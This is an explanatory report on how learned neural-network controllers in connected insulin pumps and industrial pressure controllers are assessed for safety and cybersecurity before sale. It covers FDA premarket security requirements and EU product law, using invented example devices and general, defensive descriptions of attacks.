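# Certifying learned controllers in networked medical and industrial devices before sale

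## Learned controllers, connected devices and market approval

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose output directly drives a physical device such as a pump, valve or motor. Most automatic controllers still use a formula that an engineer wrote and can explain term by term. A learned controller instead uses a large set of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training.

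Many of these devices are also connected to a network, so manufacturers can update their software after the sale and outsiders may be able to access them. Before a device goes on the market, someone has to assess its trained behaviour, the software around it and the possibility that both will change. A regulator or government-backed assessor does this for medical devices, and a private laboratory often does it for industrial equipment. Certification, in the broad sense, is any such formal decision that a product meets stated safety requirements.

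### Control loops

Automatic control runs in a loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a sensor that measures a physical property, a controller that turns the measurement and a target into a command, and an actuator (a valve, switch or motor) that carries out the command. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats after anything from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers call the loop closed when each output affects the next input. One poor command then often does little damage, because the next measurement shows the error and the controller can correct it. A small bias that persists over many cycles is worse, and testing outputs one at a time tends to miss it.

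The classic hand-written controller is PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Write $e(t)$ for the gap between the measured value and the target. The command is then

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

*From algorithm to alarm* gives the three terms of a PID controller for insulin as the distance of glucose from its target, the accumulated gap over time, and the speed at which glucose is changing. An engineer tunes three constants, and a reviewer can ask what happens if one of them doubles. But PID only reacts, and *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* notes that after meals, glucose can rise faster than the controller can respond.

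Model predictive control (MPC) looks ahead. It uses a mathematical model of the process to predict what a planned series of commands would do, and picks the series that keeps the prediction closest to the target:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(\hat g_k - g^*\right)^2$$

Here $\hat g_k$ is the predicted glucose $k$ steps ahead and $g^*$ is the target. The controller issues only the first command, then solves the problem again at the next step. Most insulin systems on sale predict 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. With five-minute steps, $N$ is between 6 and 12. The body's response to insulin is not linear, but practical designs have mostly used linear models. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (2026) attributes this to the computing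 power needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

A learned controller computes $u = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ holds recent measurements and $\theta$ the trained weights. It is commonly trained by reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes a reward function that scores outcomes (for example, points for glucose in range and a heavy penalty for low glucose), runs the network in a simulator, and has the training software adjust $\theta$ towards higher scores. The engineer expresses the intended behaviour through the reward and the simulator. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and studying the effect of doubling one is rarely informative. However, the controller can follow a nonlinear process with little computation, and it sometimes performs better than a conventional one. In a furnace demonstration by Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of plant controls, an automatically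 tuned PID controller took about 30 minutes to settle and a learned one took about 10.

The boundary between the two families is somewhat blurred, because the predictive model inside an MPC controller may itself be trained to recognise patterns in past data. Such a system still falls outside the definition of a learned controller because a written optimisation step stands between the trained model and the pump, but a reviewer would have many of the same worries about it.

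### A pump and a pressure valve

An invented connected insulin pump, with illustrative figures throughout, gets a glucose reading every five minutes from a sensor under the skin. The pump contains an embedded system, a computer built into a device to run it, with limited memory, power and processing. The computer feeds the last twelve readings and the last twelve doses into a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, which outputs the next dose. The network has 1,889 weights, takes up under 8 kilobytes of memory and calculates 288 doses a day. A phone app connects to the pump by radio, displays the readings, lets the wearer request extra insulin at meals, and passes on software updates from the manufacturer.

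The industrial example, also invented, is a pressure controller in a chemical plant. A network of similar size reads the pressure in a vessel ten times a second and sets how far a vent valve opens. The controller is connected to the plant's network so that operators can monitor it and engineers can load new software. Such a controller is plausible, since Yokogawa lists pressure among the uses of its own learned controller, which supports cycles as short as a hundredth of a second.

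An assessor's conclusions about either device depend heavily on whether its weights ever change. If the weights are frozen, the manufacturer sets all 1,889 at the factory and every pump keeps the same ones for life, so a test of the network on one pump holds for the network on all of them. The surroundings can still change. In a joint announcement with ENEOS Materials, a Japanese rubber producer, Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same trained model stayed in use at a chemical plant after engineers had modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The companies present this as a sign of robustness, and it may well be one, but it also means that the model was by then controlling a somewhat different plant.

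The pump's manufacturer collects a year of data, retrains the network and sends out the new weights in an update, perhaps together with new firmware (the software stored in an embedded system that operates its hardware). The network stays the same between updates, but each update gives the pump a new dosing function, and the old test results apply only to the previous one. Retraining doesn't have to be a big job. With Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service*, customers work on their own control models using a training tool in the cloud.

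Adapting weights change during use because the controller keeps training on the wearer's own readings. After a month, no two pumps compute quite the same doses, and none computes exactly what the manufacturer tested. The evidence would have to cover the learning procedure and the limits on how far it can move the weights. The closest product on the market is the iLet Bionic Pancreas, whose dosing software the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. Galeano and colleagues describe its algorithm as adaptive, starting from body weight alone and needing only a rough description of each meal. The algorithm is proprietary, and they do not describe it as a neural network. If it only adjusts a few dosing parameters, that is a much smaller change than retraining a network.

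### Safety and security

Safety here means freedom from harm caused by faults, such as a sensor drifting, a motor sticking, or the learned controller computing a bad dose in a situation its training did not cover. Security means protection from people who try to make the device misbehave. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, draws a similar distinction between safety with respect to a system's state, such as staying inside a set of safe conditions, and safety with respect to adversaries. The distinction affects what counts as evidence, because a manufacturer can estimate how often a motor fails at random, but an attacker deliberately searches for a weakness that works.

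A security flaw in the pump can become a safety failure. Suppose the firmware lets any phone within radio range pair with the pump without checking whose phone it is. While the wearer is asleep, an intruder pairs with the pump and requests ten units of insulin as if for a meal, and the pump delivers them. Over the next hour, the sensor correctly reports falling glucose and the network correctly cuts its own doses to zero, but glucose keeps falling because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Every component has worked as designed, so a safety analysis that looks only for broken parts would find nothing wrong, and a flawless neural network would not have helped. In the plant, if an intruder holds the vent valve shut, a spring-loaded relief valve that no software controls may still release the pressure. The pump's wearer has to rely on an alarm and on having something sugary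 within reach.

Real pumps have had flaws of this type. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled certain MiniMed pumps and offered replacements to an estimated 4,000 US patients (American Hospital Association, 2019). FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* warned that an unauthorised person nearby could connect wirelessly and change the settings so that the pump delivered too much insulin. Another alert, in September 2022, concerned the MiniMed 600 series, which was vulnerable while pairing with other components, according to the American College of Physicians' *Alert warns about cybersecurity risk with insulin pump system* (2022). In both cases the danger came from access to the pump, regardless of how sophisticated its dosing algorithm was. An attack can also do harm by stopping equipment altogether. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites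 incidents that disabled devices and hospital networks and delayed care.

### Routes to market

A medical device reaches the US market by one of three main routes. In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. De Novo classification is for a new type of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding, is for high-risk devices and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. All three involve a premarket submission, the file a manufacturer gives the regulator to get permission to sell, and the FDA expects it to include security documentation.

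Insulin controllers show how the De Novo and 510(k) routes connect. US law puts any new type of device in class III, the highest risk class, until the FDA decides otherwise. In July 2019 Tandem Diabetes Care asked for De Novo classification of its Control-IQ dosing software, and that December the agency placed it in class II. Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller* reports that the FDA's announcement named exploited security flaws as one possible cause of wrong insulin delivery. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) then wrote the conditions into regulation. Manufacturers must supply representative clinical data, and their controllers must pair securely, operate safely when communication drops out, log every command, and have a mechanism for updating their software. Later controllers of the same type can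 use the 510(k) route, which can be quick. The FDA received the submission for the twiist insulin delivery system on 21 May 2026 and cleared it on 17 June, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

The invented pump's network would fit the wording of that regulation, which covers any device that automatically calculates drug doses and commands a connected pump to deliver them, whatever the method of calculation. Substantial equivalence would be harder to show, because a device with different technology must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer would have to show this for a network with 1,889 trained weights, compared with a predicate that runs, for example, MPC. If the FDA disagreed, the manufacturer could still seek approval through De Novo or PMA.

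In Europe, the manufacturer puts a CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the applicable EU law. Manufacturers check many lower-risk products themselves, but higher-risk ones, including automated insulin systems, need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. European and US decisions on the same product can be years apart. The CamAPS FX insulin algorithm received its CE mark in March 2020 and FDA clearance in May 2024. According to Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system*, the algorithm still had no compatible pump with US clearance in 2026.

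Most industrial equipment in the United States needs no such federal approval before sale. Customers and insurers typically press for certification, and a private laboratory tests the product against a published standard. IEC 61508 is the main standard for control equipment whose failure could injure people. NIST also lists ISASecure, a private scheme that certifies control products against the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards. A vendor can also sell a learned controller without a certificate for the model itself. When Yokogawa launched its learned controller, the offer consisted of software, a licence and optional consulting and training. It did not mention outside certification for the models that customers would train.

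### What is on sale in 2026

AI is now common in medical devices, but as far as public records show, AI that moves an actuator is not. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 entries up to June 2026 in the FDA's list of authorised devices that use AI. Radiology accounts for 76% of them, mostly scanners with built-in AI and software that processes scans, and 96% of all entries came through the 510(k) route. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports nearly the same proportions among 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025.

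Neither count separates controllers from other devices, but the review panels give a rough upper limit for drug delivery. The FDA sends insulin controllers to its clinical chemistry panel, which has nine entries on the list. The general hospital panel, which covers infusion pumps, has six. Even if all fifteen were learned controllers, which is unlikely, they would make up less than 1% of the total. Other kinds of controllers could be listed under other panels. Alshahrani found 21 recent neurology entries for surgical navigation and robotic guidance, but the list does not show whether a trained model moves anything in those devices. The FDA also says that the list is incomplete. It compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so a learned controller that its manufacturer described only as an algorithm might not appear.

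The evidence is better for insulin because the type of algorithm in most commercial systems is public. Galeano and colleagues report MPC in CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ, PID in the MiniMed 780G, and fuzzy logic (graded if-then rules) in MD-Logic. They name no neural network in any product. The term "AI-driven" does not reliably indicate a learned controller. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Wearable Sensing Technologies* applies it to insulin pumps but gives fuzzy logic, MPC and PID as their foundation. Neural-network dosing is still largely at the research stage. For example, the controller in *An Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Network Architecture for Predictive Insulin Delivery* (2026) has not yet driven a physical pump.

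At least one industrial product plainly qualifies, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controller, which has been on sale since February 2023. Yokogawa gave no number of installations in its launch announcement. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that very few studies cover real deployments in industrial energy systems. The best-documented case is the ENEOS Materials plant, where operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. The learned controller took over for a 35-day trial in early 2022 and, by ENEOS's account, has now run for more than four years without model-related problems. It cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. These figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the fullest recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement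 learning in control of a chemical plant*.

Yoshiro Sakura, who presented the project for ENEOS, said that the model "was never the only safety barrier." Engineers trained it on a simulator they had built from plant data, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted ones by hand. Since then the model has worked within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can switch the model off.

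## What the FDA asks about software security before clearance

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented insulin pump tries the 510(k) route. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets part of what its premarket submission must contain on security. Congress added the section in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. Most of the detail comes from FDA guidance, in a version dated 3 February 2026. The guidance is not binding, so where the FDA writes "should", it means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the statute.

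### Legal duties and recommendations

The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires the manufacturer of a "cyber device" to send the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could use) after the sale. The manufacturer must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and must make patches available. It must also provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists every software component in the product, including purchased and open-source ones. The government can add requirements by regulation and exempt whole types of device.

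The FDA recommends threat models, architecture diagrams and penetration tests as ways to show the "reasonable assurance" that the law requires. The statutory section does not mention them.

| Part of the file | Section 524B | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model, risk assessment, architecture views, security tests | Not named, but the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance of security | Recommends all of them as evidence |
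| SBOM | Required | Recommends a machine-readable format, with support status and end-of-support dates |
| Known vulnerabilities | No list required before sale | Recommends a full list, with a risk assessment for each |
| Plan for flaws found after sale | Required | Recommends named staff, sources to monitor, patch timelines and periodic tests |
| Security information for users | Not named | Recommends listing ports, secure settings and the end of support |

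In practice, however, reviewers now treat the guidance's appendix of security controls as a mandatory checklist, according to Medcrypt's *Navigating the 2026 FDA Cybersecurity Landscape* (2026). Medcrypt sells security services to device makers, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but the claim is plausible because a manufacturer that argues for an alternative method has to do so while its product waits for clearance.

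The FDA added a chapter on section 524B in the June 2025 version of the guidance, and the 2026 version changed little of substance. The agency made the February revision under its procedure for minor changes, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). The main edit replaced references to the old US quality rules with references to ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers manage design and production (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026).

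### What counts as a cyber device

A device is a cyber device if it can connect to the internet, includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, and has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The pump meets all three criteria because it runs the manufacturer's firmware and exchanges commands by radio with a phone that is online.

The pump might still fall into the category with its radio removed. The FDA counts any device that can connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally", by any means, and its examples include USB, Ethernet and serial ports. A service port that a technician plugs a laptop into for ten minutes a year would be enough. The agency argues that if a device can connect, someone may connect it, whatever the manufacturer intended. It points to WannaCry, malicious software that spread through hospitals in 2017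 and disabled medical devices along with office computers.

Counting a serial port as an "ability to connect to the internet" is a broad reading, because the port has no connection until someone attaches another machine. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device “select updates” guidance* concludes that the FDA will probably regard any device that can receive a software update as a cyber device. That would include nearly all learned controllers in medicine.

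Among devices that meet the definition, the FDA expects more documentation for those with higher security risk. In its example, a thermometer with no connections needs only a limited analysis, but one that feeds a safety-critical control loop needs much more. The pump's glucose sensor also feeds such a loop.

### Threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker could do to a system, where they could get in and what would stop them. The FDA recommends that it cover the whole system, which for the pump includes the glucose sensor, the phone app and the update server. It should also cover each stage of the product's life, including the supply chain, the factory, maintenance and disposal. A discarded pump may still hold the wearer's data and the cryptographic keys that identified it.

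The manufacturer has to state its assumptions, and the FDA suggests a pessimistic one for hospitals: an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay messages. Suppose the wearer is admitted to hospital and the phone joins the hospital's Wi-Fi. If the app relays meal requests from a carer's phone over that network, then each of the three abilities calls for a different protection:

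- **Altering.** The attacker changes a request for two units of insulin into one for twelve. Cryptographic authentication lets the pump detect the change. An ordinary checksum does not, because it only catches accidental noise and the attacker can simply recalculate it.
- **Dropping.** The attacker blocks messages. No cryptography can force a message through, so the pump needs a safe way to work alone, and the manufacturer has to specify how long it can do so.
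- **Replaying.** The attacker records a genuine request and sends it again an hour later. The copy is as authentic as the original. The usual defence is a nonce, a number that the pump accepts only once.

The FDA mentions the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump as one where forged data could injure someone. It also recommends that a device require a physical action, such as pressing a switch, where an unauthenticated command could cause harm. If the wearer had to press a button on the pump before each meal dose, an intruder who paired with the pump at night and requested ten units would fail. The button would be a small inconvenience at every meal. Automatic doses need a different protection because the wearer can't press a button 288 times a day.

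### Exploitability instead of probability

Device makers normally assess safety under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. They estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and use both estimates to decide which risks need more work. The FDA recommends a separate security assessment that replaces likelihood with exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a vulnerability.

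An illustrative bug shows why. Say that the pump's firmware misreads one rare pattern of corrupted data from the glucose sensor and delivers a large dose. Radio noise produces this pattern once in a billion readings. The pump takes 288 readings a day, so the expected number of failures per pump per year is

$$288 \times 365 \times 10^{-9} \approx 0.0001$$

This is about one failure in 9,500 years of use. Even with 10,000 pumps in service, the manufacturer would expect roughly one failure a year. It might still fix the bug, because a large dose of insulin can be dangerous, but it can at least quantify the risk and compare it with others.

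Suppose an attacker learns the pattern and can imitate the sensor. They can then send the pattern to any pump within range as often as they like. The one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply here because it described radio noise. The manufacturer can't use past data to find a better figure either, because the rate depends on whether someone decides to attack, and a published method can change that overnight. The FDA similarly says that a software defect may be acceptable from a safety standpoint when ordinary users encounter it only sporadically, but unacceptable once someone can trigger it continuously.

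An engineer can assess exploitability by examining the product. The FDA adapts its definition from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scheme whose factors include how close the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user must act first. The imitation attack needs radio range but no password and no mistake by the wearer, so it would rate as fairly easy. If the pump authenticated its sensor properly, the same bug would be much harder to exploit.

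Ratings usually become too mild over time, because the FDA expects a flaw that a hired tester exploited before launch to become easier for real attackers to exploit as the years pass. It therefore recommends that manufacturers either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. New devices should not contain any flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). AI has also made the need for rare expertise a weak reason to leave a flaw in a pump that people will wear for years. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* summarises a May 2026 paper by Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information, and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics. They found that people with little security training had used Anthropic's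 Claude Mythos Preview model to produce working attacks overnight.

One drawback of rating exploitability is that the ratings cannot be added up to give a total for the device, as probabilities in principle can. Because the same patient bears both security and safety risks, the FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. A protection against one kind of risk can create the other. For example, a pump that locks itself after five failed pairing attempts would stop someone guessing the code, but it would also let someone cut the wearer off from the phone app by deliberately failing five times.

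Christian Espinosa, who runs the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, reviewed more than 30 letters in which the FDA had asked his firm's clients for more information. He reports in *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* that the FDA objected to ratings based on likelihood in 30% of the letters. Reviewers also challenged manufacturers who had offered screws, enclosures and trained staff as security controls.

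### SBOM and known vulnerabilities

The pump's SBOM would list an operating system, the Bluetooth software, a cryptography library, the code that runs the neural network, the manufacturer's own dosing program, and anything these depend on. Each entry gives details such as the component's supplier, name, version and relationship to other components. The FDA takes these fields from a 2021 document by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. Blue Goat Cyber's *510k cybersecurity* reports that CISA published a replacement list on 29 July 2026, so the expected fields may change.

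The FDA recommends that the manufacturer also state, for each component, whether the supplier actively maintains it, no longer maintains it or has abandoned it, and the date support ends. Suppose the pump goes on sale in 2027, wearers keep it for four years, and the supplier of the cryptography library stops support in 2028. For most of the pump's life, nobody outside the company would be fixing that library. The manufacturer should explain in the submission how it would update or replace the component. One option is source code escrow, in which an independent party holds a copy of the supplier's code and releases it if the supplier stops supporting the product.

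A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a shared component. The FDA cites SweynTooth, a group of flaws in commonly used Bluetooth software that raised safety concerns across a broad range of devices. A manufacturer with an accurate SBOM can find out in minutes whether its device contains the affected version. Without one, engineers have to search the code, and some of it may belong to suppliers who won't share it.

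The guidance does not mention trained weights, and no public database lists vulnerabilities for a particular set of 1,889 weights. But the FDA draws on a NIST definition of software that includes data stored in hardware, so a manufacturer could reasonably list the weights file as a component with its own version number. The agency also recently recognised a separate report on threats specific to trained models, by the medical technology standards body AAMI (2026).

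Next the manufacturer lists every known vulnerability in the device and its components, states how it found each one, assesses the effect on safety and security, and describes the protection against it. The protection may be a compensating control, meaning one outside the flawed software, such as a firewall. Medcrypt reports that reviewers compare SBOMs with public vulnerability databases, and that an undisclosed match casts doubt on the manufacturer's whole development process. Many matches are harmless, such as when the flaw is in a function that the pump never calls. Manufacturers can explain these in a companion file called a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange).

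SBOM problems appeared in 90% of the letters Espinosa reviewed, more than any other kind of problem. Most manufacturers had included an SBOM but omitted information about its components, such as support status or end-of-support dates. One reviewer questioned components that were ten and sixteen years past end of life.

### Architecture views and security tests

Architecture views are diagrams with explanations, detailed enough for a reviewer to trace data or a command from one end of the system to the other. The FDA recommends at least four types. One is the global system view, which shows every connection, including those to the update server and the wearer's home network. Another is the updatability and patchability view, which shows an update's path from that server to the pump, including any equipment on the way that the manufacturer does not control. Security use case views show how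 individual functions, such as a meal request, proceed during normal operation and interruptions.

The multi-patient harm view has no obvious counterpart in ordinary testing. Unlike motors, which wear out at different times in different pumps, connected devices can all fail at once. The FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. For the pump, the worst case is an attacker who takes over the update server and sends every wearer the same harmful firmware. A digital signature on each update helps only if the attacker cannot also obtain the signing key. The FDA also recommends designs in which taking one device apart does not reveal the keys of the others, which rules out storing a single master key in every pump. Serial numbers are also poor keys, because patients may read them out over the phone during a recall.

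Manufacturers then have to show that the protections work. Security testers look for ways to make the pump do something it shouldn't. In fuzz testing, a program sends the pump huge numbers of malformed messages to see whether any crash it. Testers also look for built-in passwords and try to combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Penetration testers try to break in as an attacker would. The FDA wants their original report, including the test's scope, duration, methods and findings, and how independent the testers were of the device's designers.

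These tests can show only that particular people failed to break into the pump in a particular time, not that it is secure, so the FDA cares about who the testers were and how long they had. Security testing came up in 70% of the letters in Espinosa's sample. Some manufacturers had submitted an automated scan for known flaws as if it were a penetration test, and one had argued that a wireless, cloud-connected device did not need a penetration test. Medcrypt adds that reviewers now question low- and medium-rated findings that the manufacturer has left open without a justification.

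### Patching duties after sale

Before sale, the manufacturer must by law submit a plan for keeping the device secure afterward. The FDA recommends that the plan name the people responsible, the sources they will monitor, the schedule for further security tests, and the time needed to develop and release a patch. It should also explain coordinated disclosure, the process by which outside researchers report a flaw and the company informs users. If the manufacturer already sells similar devices, the FDA would like to see what share of identified vulnerabilities it patched, how long this took, and how long the patches then took to reach devices in use.

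Section 524B requires manufacturers to make patches available for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle that they can reasonably justify. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, they must make patches available as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. A risk is uncontrolled when existing protections are inadequate and leave an unacceptable risk of harm to patients.

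The first label is confusing because a "known unacceptable vulnerability" may pose only a small, controlled risk. The FDA includes flaws not currently known to cause uncontrolled risk, and it says some of these updates may serve mainly to keep the software supportable. Suppose the pump's cryptography library has a flaw in a function that the firmware never uses. The manufacturer could fix it on a routine update cycle, perhaps every six months, but would have to justify that interval. The pairing flaw that lets a stranger request insulin belongs in the second group. The routine update interval should be shorter for riskier devices, and the FDA contrasts a connected thermometer with a surgical robot. It adds that a harmless-looking device can give an attacker a way into more dangerous ones.

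Neither duty has a deadline in days, but the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already on the market gives timeframes for uncontrolled risks. According to *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the guidance recommends that the manufacturer tell users within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability and distribute a fix within 60. Because these are recommendations, a manufacturer that took longer would not automatically have broken the law.

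The law requires the manufacturer to make a patch available, but not to make sure every pump receives it. The FDA also counts only changes to device code that address a cyber risk as patches. If the manufacturer retrains a learned controller because it doses badly after a patient exercises heavily, the change is an ordinary safety correction under other rules and may need new approval.

### How weak security can sink a 510(k)

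A 510(k) depends on comparison with a predicate, but copying the predicate's security does not guarantee clearance. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that sounds alarms at a central nursing station. The new product lacks the encryption needed to resist a recently identified threat, so the agency concludes that its risks are greater than the predicate's and asks for more performance data. If the data are inadequate, the FDA would probably find the product not substantially equivalent, because nurses rely on accurate alarms and an attacker could interfere with them. The product could not then be sold through the 510(k) route.

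The comparison therefore changes over time. A predicate from 2019 may have had adequate security for the threats of 2019, but the new pump has to deal with those of 2026. The same design could have been cleared a few years ago but be refused now. Excellent dosing results would not make up for inadequate security, because they come from trials in which nobody was attacking the pump.

When Congress passed section 524B, it stated that the section does not limit the FDA's existing authority over safety and effectiveness, which may include security. The FDA interprets this to mean that it can consider whether there is reasonable assurance of cybersecurity when deciding on a device, whatever its route to market.

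### Evidence on whether the reviews work

The FDA can refuse a submission before detailed review begins. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026*, since October 2023 it has had a policy of refusing submissions that lack comprehensive security information. Security problems may more often come up during the review. The agency then sends a deficiency letter, which stops the review clock and gives the manufacturer 180 days to reply, as Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA cybersecurity deficiency letters* explains. It is hard to establish how often either happens, because the available figures come from consultants and not from the agency.

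Espinosa's review is the most detailed of these. Apart from the SBOM and testing problems, the FDA said in 70% of letters that the manufacturer had described its security controls too vaguely, for example by mentioning passwords but no rules for them. It also found gaps in the security information for users in 70% of letters and criticised the risk assessment in 60%. The sample includes only Blue Goat Cyber clients who had received a letter with security questions, so it cannot show what share of all submissions draw such questions. It does suggest that reviewers read the files closely, since a cursory review would not have noticed a missing end-of-support date.

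Before Section 524B, FDA reviewers already looked for security documents and often had to ask for missing ones, according to a review by the inspector general of the US health department, summarised in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The inspector general recommended that the agency build security more fully into its review process. Section 524B gave reviewers a firmer legal basis for requesting these documents.

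Nobody seems to have measured whether the FDA's requirements have made patients safer. GAO reports that, according to the health department's data, medical devices were not among the most common ways attackers got into hospital systems, so a fall in attacks through devices would be difficult to detect.

Buyers provide some indirect evidence. In a March 2026 survey of 551 people involved in buying medical devices, 56% said their organisation had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% a year earlier, and 35% would not consider a device without a software bill of materials (SBOM). TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* reports that 79% said regulation had influenced their purchasing. RunSafe Security, which ran the survey, sells protection for embedded software. The rise in rejections could have several causes, but it is more likely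 that buyers became stricter than that devices suddenly got worse.

A manufacturer remains legally exposed after clearance. Breaching the statutory duty on security processes and patches is a prohibited act under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns that security failings now also carry a risk under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. A company could face a claim under that law if it sold insecure pumps to a federal health programme and said they met the rules.

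### Objections from manufacturers and hospitals

Manufacturers' main complaint is the amount of work. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, argues that small firms and software start-ups may struggle with the requirements and that the burden could hold back innovation. The broad definition of a cyber device adds to the burden because it includes products with very little software. The worry is reasonable, since a company must pay for a penetration test and a full set of architecture views however few devices it sells.

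The FDA has partly answered this objection. It requests more documentation for higher-risk devices, and after comments on its 2024 draft, it clarified which documents it expects for modifications unlikely to affect security. It also classed the 2025 guidance as a deregulatory action. But the objection is weak for the pump. A device that could kill its wearer if sent a radio command ought to have a penetration test, and a company that cannot afford one probably cannot afford to support the pump for years afterwards.

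Hospitals have different complaints, mostly about what happens after the purchase. Some organisations told GAO's auditors that vendors may charge extra for protections such as encryption or antivirus software. Of the 14 organisations that described problems with federal support, eight had trouble understanding government alerts about vulnerabilities, and six did not always know whom to contact. Hospitals also depend on vendors for fixes and cannot easily switch off clinical systems to install them. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida says that thin or negative margins make advanced security tools hard to afford. Better submissions to the FDA do little to solve these problems, although a hospital with an SBOM can check whether a new alert applies to its own equipment.

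The biggest gap is devices already in use. Section 524B does not apply to a device submitted to the FDA before 29 March 2023, unless the manufacturer makes a new submission for a change. GAO cites an FBI notice reporting that, as of January 2022, 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. In RunSafe's 2026 survey, nearly 30% of buyers said their organisations were still using devices past the end of support.

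The FDA's general authority over safety also covers devices cleared before the law passed, as a note in the U.S. Code confirms. The agency can issue alerts, send warning letters and work with manufacturers on recalls. FDA officials told GAO in 2023 that it was too early to know whether they needed more powers. But the agency generally does not regulate how hospitals use or maintain equipment they have bought. An MRI scanner can stay in service for decades after approval, long after its manufacturer has stopped sending updates.

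## European law for connected devices and industrial controllers

In the European Union, a manufacturer works out which product laws cover its device, meets all of them and attaches one CE mark, rather than filing a single security submission like the one the FDA reviews. The laws set general requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access, and leave most of the technical detail to standards. A standard becomes harmonised once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, and authorities then presume that a product built to it meets the matching legal requirements. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance in its own way.

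The invented pump and pressure controller fall under largely different laws:

| Law | Product covered | Who assesses | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Pressure controller | Manufacturer | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Pressure controller, if part of a machine | Usually the manufacturer, but a notified body for "self-evolving" safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
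| Pressure Equipment Directive | Pressure controller, if it protects a vessel | Notified body | July 2016 |
| Medical Device Regulation | Pump | Notified body | May 2021 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Pump, and in some cases the pressure controller | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

Rules on electrical safety and radio equipment may apply as well, but they have little bearing on trained behaviour.

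### Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device, even indirectly. It applies to the pressure controller, which operators monitor over the plant's network. The Act excludes medical devices such as the pump, but it covers the wearer's phone and home router.

The Act sorts products by their core function. Most belong to a default class, and their manufacturers assess compliance themselves. "Important" products are split into two classes. Manufacturers of Class I products, which include operating systems, routers and password managers, may assess compliance themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Class II products, which include firewalls, always need an outside assessor. For a few "critical" products, such as smart meter gateways, the Commission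 can require a European security certificate.

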